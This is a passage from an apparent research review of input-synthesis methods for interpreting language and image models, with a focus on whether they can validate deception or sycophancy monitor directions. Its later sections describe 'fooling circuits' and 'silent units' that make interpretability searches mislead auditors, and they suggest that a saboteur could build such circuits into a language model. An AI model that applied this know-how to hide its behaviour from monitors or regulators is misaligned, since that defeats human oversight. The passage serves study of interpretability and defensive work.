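Cardoso and colleagues also compared three methods on 60 latents, generating one text per latent with each: plain GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty of 1.0, and their own method, ADAPT. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, scored every text from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

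Plain GCG's texts tended to be rated higher when they activated the latent more strongly, with a correlation of 0.645 between rating and activation rank (the place a text would take among the latent's top 15 dataset examples). Texts that activated a latent more than any dataset example were nearly always interpretable, even though plain GCG doesn't optimise for fluency. Adding the penalty of 1.0 made no significant difference to the ratings. ADAPT's texts were rated significantly higher than those from GCG with or without the penalty.

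Some of the texts ADAPT synthesises are gibberish but still show the intended concepts. In a separate demonstration, Cardoso and colleagues searched for texts that would activate two latents together. For a latent about Marvel films and another for words like "bit", ADAPT produced "nearby Avenger/avenulla Rd Avengers is bits", in which both concepts are easy to see. For Marvel films and magnets, it found a text containing "Stark magnet", which combines magnets with the Marvel character Tony Stark.

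The rating study is good evidence that disfluent texts can be useful, but weaker evidence that fluency doesn't matter, because a penalty of 1.0 may have been too small to change much. Suppose a garbled text has an activation of 100 and a cross-entropy of 10, and a readable one has 90 and 4. With a penalty of 1.0, the garbled text scores higher, at 90 to 86. If the activations were 10 and 9 instead, the readable text would score higher, at 5 to 0. Fifty of the 60 latents came from layers 17, 21 and 25 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, and activations tend to be much higher in later layers. Cardoso and colleagues tried penalties of up to 9.0 and found that larger ones reduced activation, but the raters never saw those texts.

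ADAPT, the best-rated method, also selects for fluency. It takes many of its tokens from the model's own predictions, and its fluency penalty rises to 3.0. Its higher ratings could come from higher activations, more natural text or both.

Graham and colleagues' own evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from the story task, and sentences with lower cross-entropy tended to get higher average ratings (a rank correlation of 0.94). This supports cross-entropy as a measure of how natural a sentence sounds, but the raters didn't assess whether natural sentences reveal more about a direction.

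### Recognising a concept without being told

The ratings in the ADAPT study also depend on what the raters knew. Before judging a text, they read Cardoso and colleagues' explanation of the latent and saw top dataset examples with the activating tokens highlighted. They could also look the latent up on Neuronpedia. This was reasonable, because the patterns behind some latents are hard to infer from examples alone. But someone who has been told to look for grand openings will find one in the text about a retail centre. The ratings therefore measure whether a text is consistent with a known label, not whether the text would have led anyone to that label.

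A useful control would have paired some texts with the wrong explanation. If the raters still found a pattern in those texts, suggestion would explain part of the high ratings.

Another weakness of the 0.645 correlation is that it compares texts for different latents. A latent that responds to one distinctive word may be easier to activate and to recognise than one that responds to a subtle property of a text's structure. Activation and ratings would then rise together even if, for any given latent, the texts that activated it more strongly were no clearer than the others.

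De Schamphelaere and colleagues used a stricter test. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write a text for any given direction, rewarding it for texts whose activations in the original model point the same way. They then gave it directions whose concepts they knew: difference-in-means directions for 334 text concepts and steering vectors for 119 personality traits and behaviours. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read eight texts for a direction and had to pick the right concept from ten descriptions.

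The judge chose correctly for 95.8% of the text concepts and 83.7% of the behaviours, where guessing would give 10%. With the eight best passages from a 10-million-token corpus, it scored 61.4% and 51.3%. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues substituted texts written for a different direction, the judge chose the original concept 0% and 4% of the time, so its correct choices depended on the texts it was shown. These results are strong evidence that readers don't need to know the label beforehand to recognise the concept in synthesised texts.

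Picking one description out of ten is still much easier than validating a label. The options for each behaviour were its two opposite poles and those of four other behaviours chosen at random, so a correlated concept would rarely be among them. One vector came from statements about deceiving a user to help them, and the judge identified it from all eight of its sets of texts. The sample that De Schamphelaere and colleagues print for it contains the words "it may be necessary at times to inflict harm". That text is about harm for a good cause and does not mention deceit. Other samples may well mention it, but this one would fit "the ends justify the means" at least as well, and the judge did not have to rule out that description.

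The printed samples for other behaviours tend to discuss the trait rather than exhibit it. For resisting shutdown, the generator produced a statement that a rational agent "in the AI takeover scenario possesses a self-preservation instinct". For concealing goals behind helpfulness, it produced a statement that appearing to do routine work can help someone conceal their true intentions. The vectors were trained on statements that a persona would or would not make, so texts about the trait are roughly what one would expect. These texts show that the direction responds to the topic. A text about concealment is not evidence that the direction also responds when the model itself deceives, which a deception monitor requires.

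Topics are also the easiest concepts for the generator to target. In a test on SAE latents, it failed to activate 29% of the latents related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of those related to topics. Even when the generator produces the right form, a reader may not notice it. All 64 texts it generated for the concept "structured lists" were lists, but the items were about politics, and the judge relied on the content.

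Synthesised texts can be accurate but cover only part of a concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe SAE latents from the generator's texts, and tested the descriptions on unseen passages. The descriptions covered 38% of the passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus text. The synthesised texts for each latent were too alike, probably because the reward favours the single best match and doesn't increase with variety.

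Sycophancy is a harder target than most of these, because whether a reply is sycophantic depends on how it relates to what the user said and to the truth. In the Bishkek example, the text has to include the professor's false claim and a reply that goes along with it. The texts were 10 tokens long in ADAPT, 12 in Thompson and colleagues' work, and 36 for the latents in ContextBench. Ten tokens can fit "You're absolutely right, professor" but hardly the false claim that would make it sycophantic. A rater who knew the label was sycophancy would probably give that text a high score, even though it is an equally good example of agreement or politeness.

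## Does a high activation show that a direction means anything?

Researchers can easily test whether a high score shows that a direction represents something by running the same search on randomly chosen directions. For example, a search on a supposed deception direction might find a text that scores higher than any passage in a large corpus. If the text is hard to interpret, its score can seem like firmer evidence that the direction represents something, even if the label is wrong.

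### Searching on random directions

Thompson and colleagues ran such searches on Pythia-12B, the model with the "for example" neuron. At each of seven layers, from layer 4 to layer 28, they drew 50 random vectors with 5,120 entries each, the size of the model's residual stream, and looked for texts that scored highly on each vector. They first rescaled each entry of the residual stream by its own mean and standard deviation, so that a few entries with unusually large values wouldn't dominate the score.

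They compared EPO with two simpler ways of finding a high-scoring text. One was to generate 1,024 strings of random tokens and keep the best, and the other was to scan 100 million tokens of the Pile. Since some random directions are easier to score highly on than others, they converted each score a into a z-score,

z = (a − m) / s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the random strings' scores on the same direction. If the random strings average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, a text that scores 34 has a z-score of 6.

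EPO scored highest when fluency did not matter, and the random strings never scored very highly. Thompson and colleagues then counted only EPO texts with a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average for Pile passages of the same length. With that limit, the corpus scan scored slightly higher than EPO. EPO worked at every layer they tried, but its scores were substantially lower in the middle layers.

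The experiment was meant to show that EPO can push the residual stream in almost any direction, but it also serves as a control for claims based on high activations. A search can find inputs that activate a random direction more strongly than anything in 100 million tokens of natural text. Achieving the same result with a claimed deception direction is therefore not, by itself, a reason to think the direction represents anything.

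In 5,120 dimensions, a random direction's cosine similarity with the direction for any particular concept is typically around 0.014 in size (1 divided by the square root of 5,120). The random direction therefore responds very slightly to almost everything the model represents. A search can look for a text in which many of these slight responses add up to a high activation, even if the text isn't about anything in particular.

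Thompson and colleagues did not test a concept direction with the same procedure, so a good deception direction might reach z-scores that no random direction can. The comparison would have to use z-scores, because raw scores tend to be higher for any direction along which the model's activations vary a lot. A difference-in-means direction is probably one of these, since it runs between two groups of real activations.

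### Untrained networks and other controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that comparisons with a meaningless alternative should be routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

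The paper reports a similar result for BERT. Linear probes on the model's activations distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with randomised weights also did well, and a statistical test could not distinguish the trained network from the randomised ones at any layer. When the probes were used to identify parts of speech instead, the trained network beat the randomised copies only in its middle layers.

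A likely reason is that even a randomised network gives each word its own consistent vector, so a probe can learn which vectors belong to words like "awful" and "wonderful". A search for text that strongly activates a sentiment direction in such a network would presumably return text full of these words. The text would fit the label even though the network had learned nothing about sentiment.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with randomised weights. A language model then described a sample of the latents, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted which tokens would activate each latent. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions predicted activations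 about equally well for the trained and randomised versions. Their predictions fell to near chance only when every token received a new random embedding each time it appeared.

The latents did differ in how abstract they were. In the randomised networks, most responded to only one or a few distinct tokens, even in late layers, while latents in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. So a synthesised text that contains the word "secret" is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about secrets. Several high-scoring texts that share a meaning but no words would be much harder to get from a randomised network.

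Random directions in a trained network are a tougher control, because the activations already carry a lot of learned information. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, each latent kept the random vector that determines which texts activate it, and training could change only its threshold and output direction. For roughly 30% of these latents, a language model could write a description that predicted with over 70% accuracy whether a passage would activate the latent, compared with 50% for guessing.

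Another version did even better, with an average accuracy of 88% compared with 90% for ordinary autoencoders, but this result is less damaging than it looks because the constraint was loose. It applied only to the output directions, so training could freely change which texts activated each latent. The output directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which still allowed up to 36% of their squared length to come from training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

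They also showed how selection can make random directions look meaningful. For each concept, such as the sentiment of a text, they searched an autoencoder's 73,728 latents for the one whose average activation best separated positive from negative examples. At one setting, a classifier that used only this latent was 65% accurate when the latents had random activating vectors, compared with 70% for an ordinary autoencoder. A search for a "deception latent" by the same method is therefore likely to have some success by chance alone.

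Comparisons of this kind go back at least to 2013. That year, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula that would also work for a concept direction. If the same procedure runs on B meaningless alternatives and k of them do at least as well as the real one, then

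p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If a search on a deception direction reaches a higher z-score than any of the searches on 20 random directions, then p = 1/21, or about 0.048. The 20 extra searches would take a little over an hour on Pythia-12B, though each direction should get several runs.

Shuffled labels would make a stricter comparison, because the resulting directions would come from the same texts as the real one. In the deception pairs that Bajwa and Poesio used, a researcher could choose at random which member of each pair to call deceptive, compute the difference in means, and search for inputs that activate that direction. But a low p-value would show only that the real direction is not arbitrary. A direction that tracks role-play would pass this test as easily as one that tracks deception.

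### Why the highest score can go to the wrong concept

Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for deception, role-play and secrecy-related vocabulary. The direction under test is a mixture of the three, with weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.53, which give it a length of 1. A difference in means could easily produce this mixture if most of the deceptive examples featured characters with something to hide.

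A plain lie with a deception strength of 5 and nothing else scores 0.6 × 5 = 3.0. A rehearsed scene with a role-play strength of 5 and a secrecy strength of 3 scores

0.6 × 5 + 0.53 × 3 = 4.59.

The search selects the scene, although nobody in it deceives anyone. A researcher who reads the scene would correctly conclude that the direction responds to role-play. But the scene doesn't show that the direction ignores deception, since a monitor with a threshold of 2.5 would flag both the plain lie and the harmless scene.

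A text that combines all three ingredients will score higher still. One in which a spy lies about a secret, with strengths of 5, 5 and 3, scores 7.59. This text would seem to confirm the label "deception", even though more than half of its score comes from role-play and secrecy.

The search result also depends on how strongly a short text can activate each ingredient. Consider a better direction, with weights of 0.8 on deception and 0.6 on role-play. Ten tokens might be enough to raise role-play to 8 but deception only to 3, because a statement needs some context to count as a lie. Role-play would then contribute 4.8 to the score and deception 2.4. The text would look mostly like role-play, although the direction gives more weight to deception.

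A real direction also has small weights on thousands of other features. If an odd string of tokens activated one of these features at a strength of 100, a weight of 0.05 would add 5 to the score. That text would be an off-distribution exploit containing neither deception nor role-play.

### What the extremes reveal about everything in between

A deception monitor has to give sensible scores to ordinary texts, few of which resemble the highest-scoring one. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved that even a perfect search for a function's highest and lowest values, which reports both values and the inputs that produce them, generally reveals little about the function's other values. They had image models in mind, but the theorems cover any function that takes a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1.

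Someone who knows only a function's highest and lowest values, and the inputs that produce them, can guess the midpoint for every other input and never be wrong by more than half the range. For most kinds of function, no method can guarantee a smaller error, because any rule that predicts from the extremes does no better on some function of the same kind with the same extremes.

One of the proofs uses functions so simple that they fit the deception problem almost exactly. Let x₁ be the amount of role-play in a text and x₂ the amount of candour, each between 0 and 1. Compare two possible scores:

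f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = 1 − x₂.

The function f measures role-play, while g measures a lack of candour, which stands in here for deception. Both give a score of 1 to a lying character (1, 0) and a score of 0 to a candid statement made out of character (0, 1). A perfect search could therefore return the same two texts for both functions. But when an actor reads out true statements (1, 1), f gives 1 and g gives 0.

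Geirhos and colleagues worked out what the extremes guarantee under various assumptions about the function:

| What is known about the function | Can its extremes predict its value elsewhere? | Can they show whether that value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
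| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"Linear" here allows an added constant, as in g. A "no" means there is no guarantee, but a prediction may still be right in particular cases. Some linear functions of two inputs can be recovered exactly, for instance when the minimum is at (0, 0). For convex functions, the proof shows that the error can't be guaranteed to be below a quarter of the range, rather than half. Geirhos and colleagues add that a similar argument applies to a few top dataset examples, because two functions can share their few highest points and still differ nearby.

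### Linear in the activations, not in the text

A concept direction might seem to escape most of these results, because its score is a linear function of the activations. But this part of the calculation was never in doubt. The researcher already has the direction v and can compute its score for any activations without searching for anything. What the researcher doesn't know is which activations a text will produce. The search works on

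f(t) = v · h(t),

where h(t) stands for everything the model does to the text t before the chosen layer. In a late layer this includes dozens of steps, many of them non-linear, that combine information from different tokens.

A token's effect on the score depends on the other tokens in the text. For example, the word "never" adds something quite different to "I told her the truth" than to "I lied to her". A search therefore can't pick the best token for each position separately, as it could if the score were linear in the text and each token added a fixed amount.

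Thompson and colleagues measured this dependence for some of their synthesised texts by trying 32 replacements for each token. At some positions, a single replacement could reduce the activation almost to zero. They studied neurons, which apply their own non-linear step, but the score of a residual-stream direction also depends on non-linear computation in the layers below it.

There is weak evidence that units closer to linear are easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues examined 84 units in an image model and measured how sharply the path of a search turned as it changed the image. People made better predictions about units whose paths were straighter at the start of the search (the rank correlation between turning angle and interpretability was −0.36). The straightness of the whole path showed no such relationship, and Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

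### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorems show that misleading units can exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and leave the frequency of such units as an open problem. They point out that training could plausibly learn their counterexamples, which are very simple functions. The result for trained networks is also limited, because the proof constructs training data for which the misleading function is optimal. Such functions may rarely be optimal for ordinary text.

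In experiments on image models, people who had seen synthesised images for a unit could predict better than chance which of two photographs would activate it strongly. This is some evidence that the images show what the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a rule for predicting a function's other values from its extremes, if it succeeds on one function, must fail on another with the same extremes. That is true across all possible functions, but a trained network may contain few of the functions on which people would fail. However, the task was easy, because one photograph activated the unit extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly.

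The "for example" neuron shows that the problem occurs in a trained language model. Someone who read only the texts that activate it most would wrongly assume that an activation of 4 also indicates an example, but many unrelated texts activate it that strongly. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that synthesised texts can mislead when they don't represent how a unit typically behaves, and suggest also looking for texts that produce less than the maximum activation.

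Researchers can avoid the theorems' limits by collecting more information than the theorems allow for. EPO already scores thousands of texts that it then discards, and those scores would give researchers some information about the middle of the range. But the discarded texts all come from a single search, so they may not include the cases that matter most for a label. Researchers can write those cases themselves and score them.

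### Weighing one text against another

Bayes' rule shows how much a single result should change someone's mind. To compare the labels "deception" and "role-play", multiply the odds before the result by the likelihood ratio:

P(result if the direction tracks deception) / P(result if it tracks role-play).

Suppose that before the search, a direction is equally likely to track deception or role-play, and the search then returns text in which a character lies. As an illustration, let the probability of this result be 0.9 for a deception direction and 0.7 for a role-play direction. The likelihood ratio is about 1.29. The probability that the direction tracks deception rises only from 0.5 to 0.56, because a role-play direction would produce such text nearly as often.

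Suppose the researcher writes an honest recital and scores it. Let the probability of a low score be 0.8 if the direction represents deception and 0.2 if it represents role-play. A low score then multiplies the odds of deception by 4, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.8. A high score would lower it from 0.5 to 0.2. Either score is far more informative than the result of the search, and the text takes only a minute to write.

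Repeating the search adds little evidence, because every run uses the same direction, and a role-play direction that yields a lying character once will probably do so again. If ten runs all returned a lying character, treating them as independent would mean multiplying the odds by 1.29 ten times, which would wrongly give about 12 to 1 in favour of deception. Extra runs mainly guard against a failed search.

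The lying character is much better evidence against the direction being meaningless. If only 2% of random directions yielded such a text, the likelihood ratio between "deception" and "random" would be 0.9/0.02 = 45. This evidence would come from the content of the text, since random directions reach high scores too. The 2% is a guess, because Thompson and colleagues did not analyse the subject matter of the texts from their random directions, only their scores and fluency. The true figure could be much higher, because people have seen convincing patterns in random directions of BERT.

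## What happened when the method was tested on image models?

Researchers have tested input synthesis far more thoroughly on image models than on language models. Erhan and colleagues introduced it for images in 2009, and the work that followed inspired Graham and colleagues' ContextBench. That work included experiments on whether networks process synthesised inputs like ordinary ones, and whether seeing synthesised inputs helps people predict a network's behaviour. Few such experiments have been done for text.

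### Separating causes from correlates

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization* that synthesising inputs separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely occur alongside them. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will mostly show whole dog faces, and a reader cannot tell which part matters. When the search starts from random noise instead, nothing pushes it to draw the rest of the face unless doing so raises the activation.

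A search with no constraints mostly produces noise and fine repetitive patterns. Olah and colleagues described these images as a kind of cheating, because they activate neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. Much of the research since 2009 has aimed to suppress them. One remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before every step, so that a pattern helps only if it still activates the neuron after small changes. Another is to train a second model on natural images and keep the search close to images that are likely under that model.

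Each remedy gives up some of the original advantage. A weakly constrained search avoids misleading correlations but may find images that have little to do with real use. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic but can bring the correlations back, since a model of natural photographs tends to put a face around an eye. With a learned model, it may also be unclear which parts of the image came from the network under study. The fluency penalty in EPO involves the same compromise.

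A single synthesised image can also suggest too narrow a label. For one neuron, the image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several images at once, with a reward for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. They checked this label against photographs from the dataset, which broadly supported it and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. They warned that feature visualisation alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

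### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues, whose theorems limit what a function's extremes can reveal, also built networks whose synthesised images were deliberately wrong. They started with Inception-V1, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and gave it a "fooling circuit" of six units. In their example, unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Unit E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthesised one. The other three units combine these signals:

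B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a number larger than any activation of D or F, such as 100. Suppose a photograph of a feather gives F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1. Then B is 0, C is 8, and A is 8, the same as the feather unit F. During a search E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. A researcher who synthesises an image for unit A will therefore see a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

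Unit E could easily tell natural images from those produced by a search, because a search starts from noise and never comes close to a natural image. It was right 99.49% of the time on images it had not seen in training. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer its own circuit, so that a search on each unit produced the image belonging to a different class. With a small change, they could make the search produce the *Mona Lisa* instead. The network's accuracy on photographs fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E occasionally made a mistake.

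Their other method needs no classifier. It works because synthesised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. In another image model, ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues added "silent units", which output zero unless a unit's activation rises above its range for natural images. A search for a strongly activating image soon exceeds that range, and the silent units then determine the image it produces. With these units added, the search gave nearly identical images for all 512 units in the chosen layer, while the network's accuracy did not change.

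*ProxPulse*, a manipulation described in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), also replaced most of a layer's synthesised images with ones that look alike. That paper shows that dataset examples can be manipulated too, so using photographs instead of synthesised images would not stop a determined saboteur.

Few developers have a reason to sabotage their own networks in this way, and Geirhos and colleagues present the circuits mainly as a proof of concept. But they mention a start-up that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator, and they advise outside auditors not to rely on the method. For an honestly trained network, the circuits show only that its behaviour on natural inputs doesn't determine what a search will find.

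### How an unmodified network processes synthesised images

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether ordinary networks also process synthesised images differently from photographs. A good synthesised image of a cat should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, including units for paws or fur in the earlier layers. They tested this on an unmodified Inception-V1, using units in its last layer because each stands for a known class.

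They chose 10 classes at random and synthesised 10 images for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. At every layer they measured how similar the activations were for different pairs of images. They then converted the results to a common scale:

processing similarity = (s − d) / (c − d),

where s is the average similarity between synthesised images and photographs of the same class, c is the average between two photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. If c = 0.5, d = 0.3 and s = 0.32, the result is 0.1. A value of 1 means that the network processes a synthesised cat as it would another photograph of a cat, and a value of 0 means that the synthesised cat is no closer to cats than a photograph of a pizza would be.

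The values were close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. They rose in the last third, but the search had optimised a unit in the last layer, so the activations just before it were bound to become more alike. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in late layers can still result from different processing.

A reviewer asked whether the images failed simply because they were unlike the training data. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one containing only objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. Even there, photographs of the same class resembled one another much more than synthesised images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. So an ordinary change of subject matter can't explain the result. The synthesised images may be further from the training data than either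 collection, but that would support the criticism of them.

Layout might also explain some of the gap. The comparison depends on where in the image each unit is active, and photographs of the same class often share a composition, such as an aeroplane against the sky. A synthesised image that repeats wings all over the frame would score low partly because the wings are in unusual places. A comparison that ignored position would show how much of the gap is due to layout.

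A synthesised image that fails the check is a poor guide to how the network processes photographs, because failure is evidence of an off-distribution exploit. But failing doesn't count as evidence that the image's label is wrong. The feather unit, for example, responds to feathers in photographs, and the image synthesised for it may also show feathers, even if the network processes that image in an unusual way.

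The check can detect exploits, but it cannot tell a concept from a correlated one. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a model trained on images where every cow stands on grass. A realistic synthesised picture of a cow in a field would pass the check, and a researcher would probably label the unit "cow". Dataset examples pass automatically because they are natural images, whether or not they mislead.

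Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore what a unit might represent, not to confirm it. They also advise researchers to look at dataset examples and to run this check on any new synthesis method.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Synthesised images could still be useful if they helped people predict how a network will respond to photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with ten people and many units from different layers of Inception-V1. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

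Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images as references, 92% with natural photographs, and close to the chance level of 50% with no references. They were more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly 72% of the time with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did about as well on randomly chosen units as on units that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret, so the result doesn't seem to depend on unusually difficult units.

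Borowski and colleagues designed the task to give people the best possible chance. One of the two photographs activated the unit extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical score. The weakly activating references may also have let people answer by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from a later experiment of this type, in which these references make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant could therefore rule out the photograph of corn without knowing what the unit does respond to. When Borowski and colleagues showed people only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

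Borowski and colleagues defend testing everyone on photographs, including participants who had been shown synthetic images, arguing that the purpose of an explanation is to describe how a unit behaves on natural inputs. The same reasoning applies to a direction that a developer wants to use as a deception monitor, since it will mostly be applied to ordinary text. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that photographs are more helpful because the network processes synthesised images very differently from natural ones.

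In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test directly whether synthesis separates causes from correlates, which the experiments above did not do. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's eye, and not to the whole face, should be able to choose correctly.

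Fifty people recruited online took part in each condition, and two of the researchers also completed every condition themselves:

| Reference images | Online participants | The two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 67% | 69% |
| Natural photographs | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important area | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

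Synthesised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. A simple rule that uses no information about the unit, and always picks the copy whose patch hides the less varied area, scores 63%. The experiment therefore does not support the claim that synthesis is better at revealing causes. It might have missed a small advantage, because even the researchers who designed the task found it hard. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using a patch of fixed size and shape also limits how precisely the task can isolate the part of an image that matters. For example, a patch that covers an eye may well cover much of the face.

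### Defences and improvements

The strongest evidence for the method comes from cases where researchers already know roughly what the images should show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied it to a model that predicts brain activity from what a person sees. The patterns in the synthesised images became larger and more complex from one visual area to the next, as neuroscientists would expect. But the images for an area that responds to faces produced about four times as much predicted activity as a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent interpret them as exaggerated, adversarial stimuli rather than typical examples. A synthesised image can therefore indicate the right concept but be a poor guide to what normally activates a unit.

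Concept directions in image models also provide some support. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues synthesised images for directions such as "pool table" and "boat". They warn that such images can be hard to interpret, but they saw exaggerated features of the intended objects and took this as a sign of some alignment with the concepts.

Many newer methods try to make the images more natural. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced one of them, MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains, MACO holds the strength of each wave constant and lets the search change only how the waves line up. This prevents the search from filling an image with fine noise. Waves of natural strength can still add up to a meaningless texture, so *Sparks of Explainability* overstates the effect when it says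 that MACO keeps the images within the space of natural ones.

Other methods use image generators to make the synthesised images realistic. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that some of these methods lose information by first turning the image into a text prompt, and it proposes a method that avoids this step. *VITAL* (2025) also tries to make synthesised images easier to understand by bringing them closer to the distribution of real ones.

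Better-looking images don't necessarily pass the processing check, because it measures how a network responds to an image. They also don't solve the cow-on-grass problem. In MACO's human study, a vision transformer was harder to interpret than two older kinds of network. The same difficulty may arise with language models, since most of them are transformers too.

### What carries over to text

Olah and colleagues trace part of the fine noise in images to network operations that shrink an image as it passes through the layers. These operations create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Standard language models have no such operations, but text searches have their own artefacts, such as the rare tokens that often appear in garbled prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggest these tokens appear so often because the model saw little of them in training, which may make them give a stronger signal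 during the search.

A saboteur could probably build a fooling circuit for a language model as well. The circuit would have to recognise synthesised inputs, and Melamed and colleagues found that a simple classifier can use a model's activations to identify garbled prompts. Silent units require a gap between natural and synthesised activations, and EPO's texts already score about three times as high as the best passages in a corpus. Fluent texts with moderate scores would be harder to recognise.

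Researchers have compared how language models process natural and machine-made prompts, though not with prompts synthesised for a concept direction. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) studied prompts that make two small OPT models recall facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. In the larger model, prompts found by automatic search, such as "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", gave the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 29% for prompts written by people.

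The researchers then measured how far different prompts for the same task activated the same units, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind, such as two written by people, but only 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. The other kinds included garbled tokens and sequences of freely optimised vectors. So a model can reach the same answer using noticeably different sets of units.

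These figures have an upper reference point but no lower one. The overlap between human prompts for unrelated tasks would show whether 13 to 26 is as low as the image results or still reflects some shared processing. Kervadec and colleagues also found that the units typical of garbled prompts in the smaller model tended to respond to programming terms, while those typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words. However, only four units met their criteria for garbled prompts, so this is weak evidence about the route as a whole. The overlap between kinds of prompt was somewhat higher in the larger model, and it is unclear whether the difference between them would persist in today's much larger models.

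Melamed and colleagues compared natural and garbled prompts in several families of models, none with more than 3 billion parameters. At each layer, they converted the activations into a prediction of the next token and measured how much the predictions for the two prompts differed. In chat models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. As with Inception-V1, much of the agreement at the end is explained by the search, which had selected garbled prompts that produced the same output as the natural ones.

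Fluent texts may do better. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a generator that writes texts for a given activation vector. When the vector comes from a real passage, the texts are about as fluent as the passage. They reproduce the vector with a cosine similarity of 0.80 on the first attempt and 0.87 for the best of 64, compared with 0.60 for the best match in a 10-million-token corpus. However, this comparison covers only layer 42, where training rewarded the generator for this kind of similarity. Earlier layers would be a fairer test because training did not reward similarity there.

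Nobody appears to have published the full check for texts synthesised to activate a concept direction. For a sycophancy direction, a researcher could collect synthesised texts, natural sycophantic replies and natural replies on unrelated subjects, all of similar length and format. The similarity between two sets of natural sycophantic replies would be the ceiling, and their similarity to the unrelated replies would be the floor. The researcher would then measure how similar the synthesised texts are to the natural sycophantic replies, and see where that falls between the floor and the ceiling at every layer up to the one where the direction applies.

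Activations from almost any two texts share a large component, so the researcher should subtract the average activation on ordinary text before comparing them, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues did. The residual stream also carries earlier results forward, so a match at one layer would partly repeat at the next. Comparing what each layer adds to the stream would avoid counting the same match many times.

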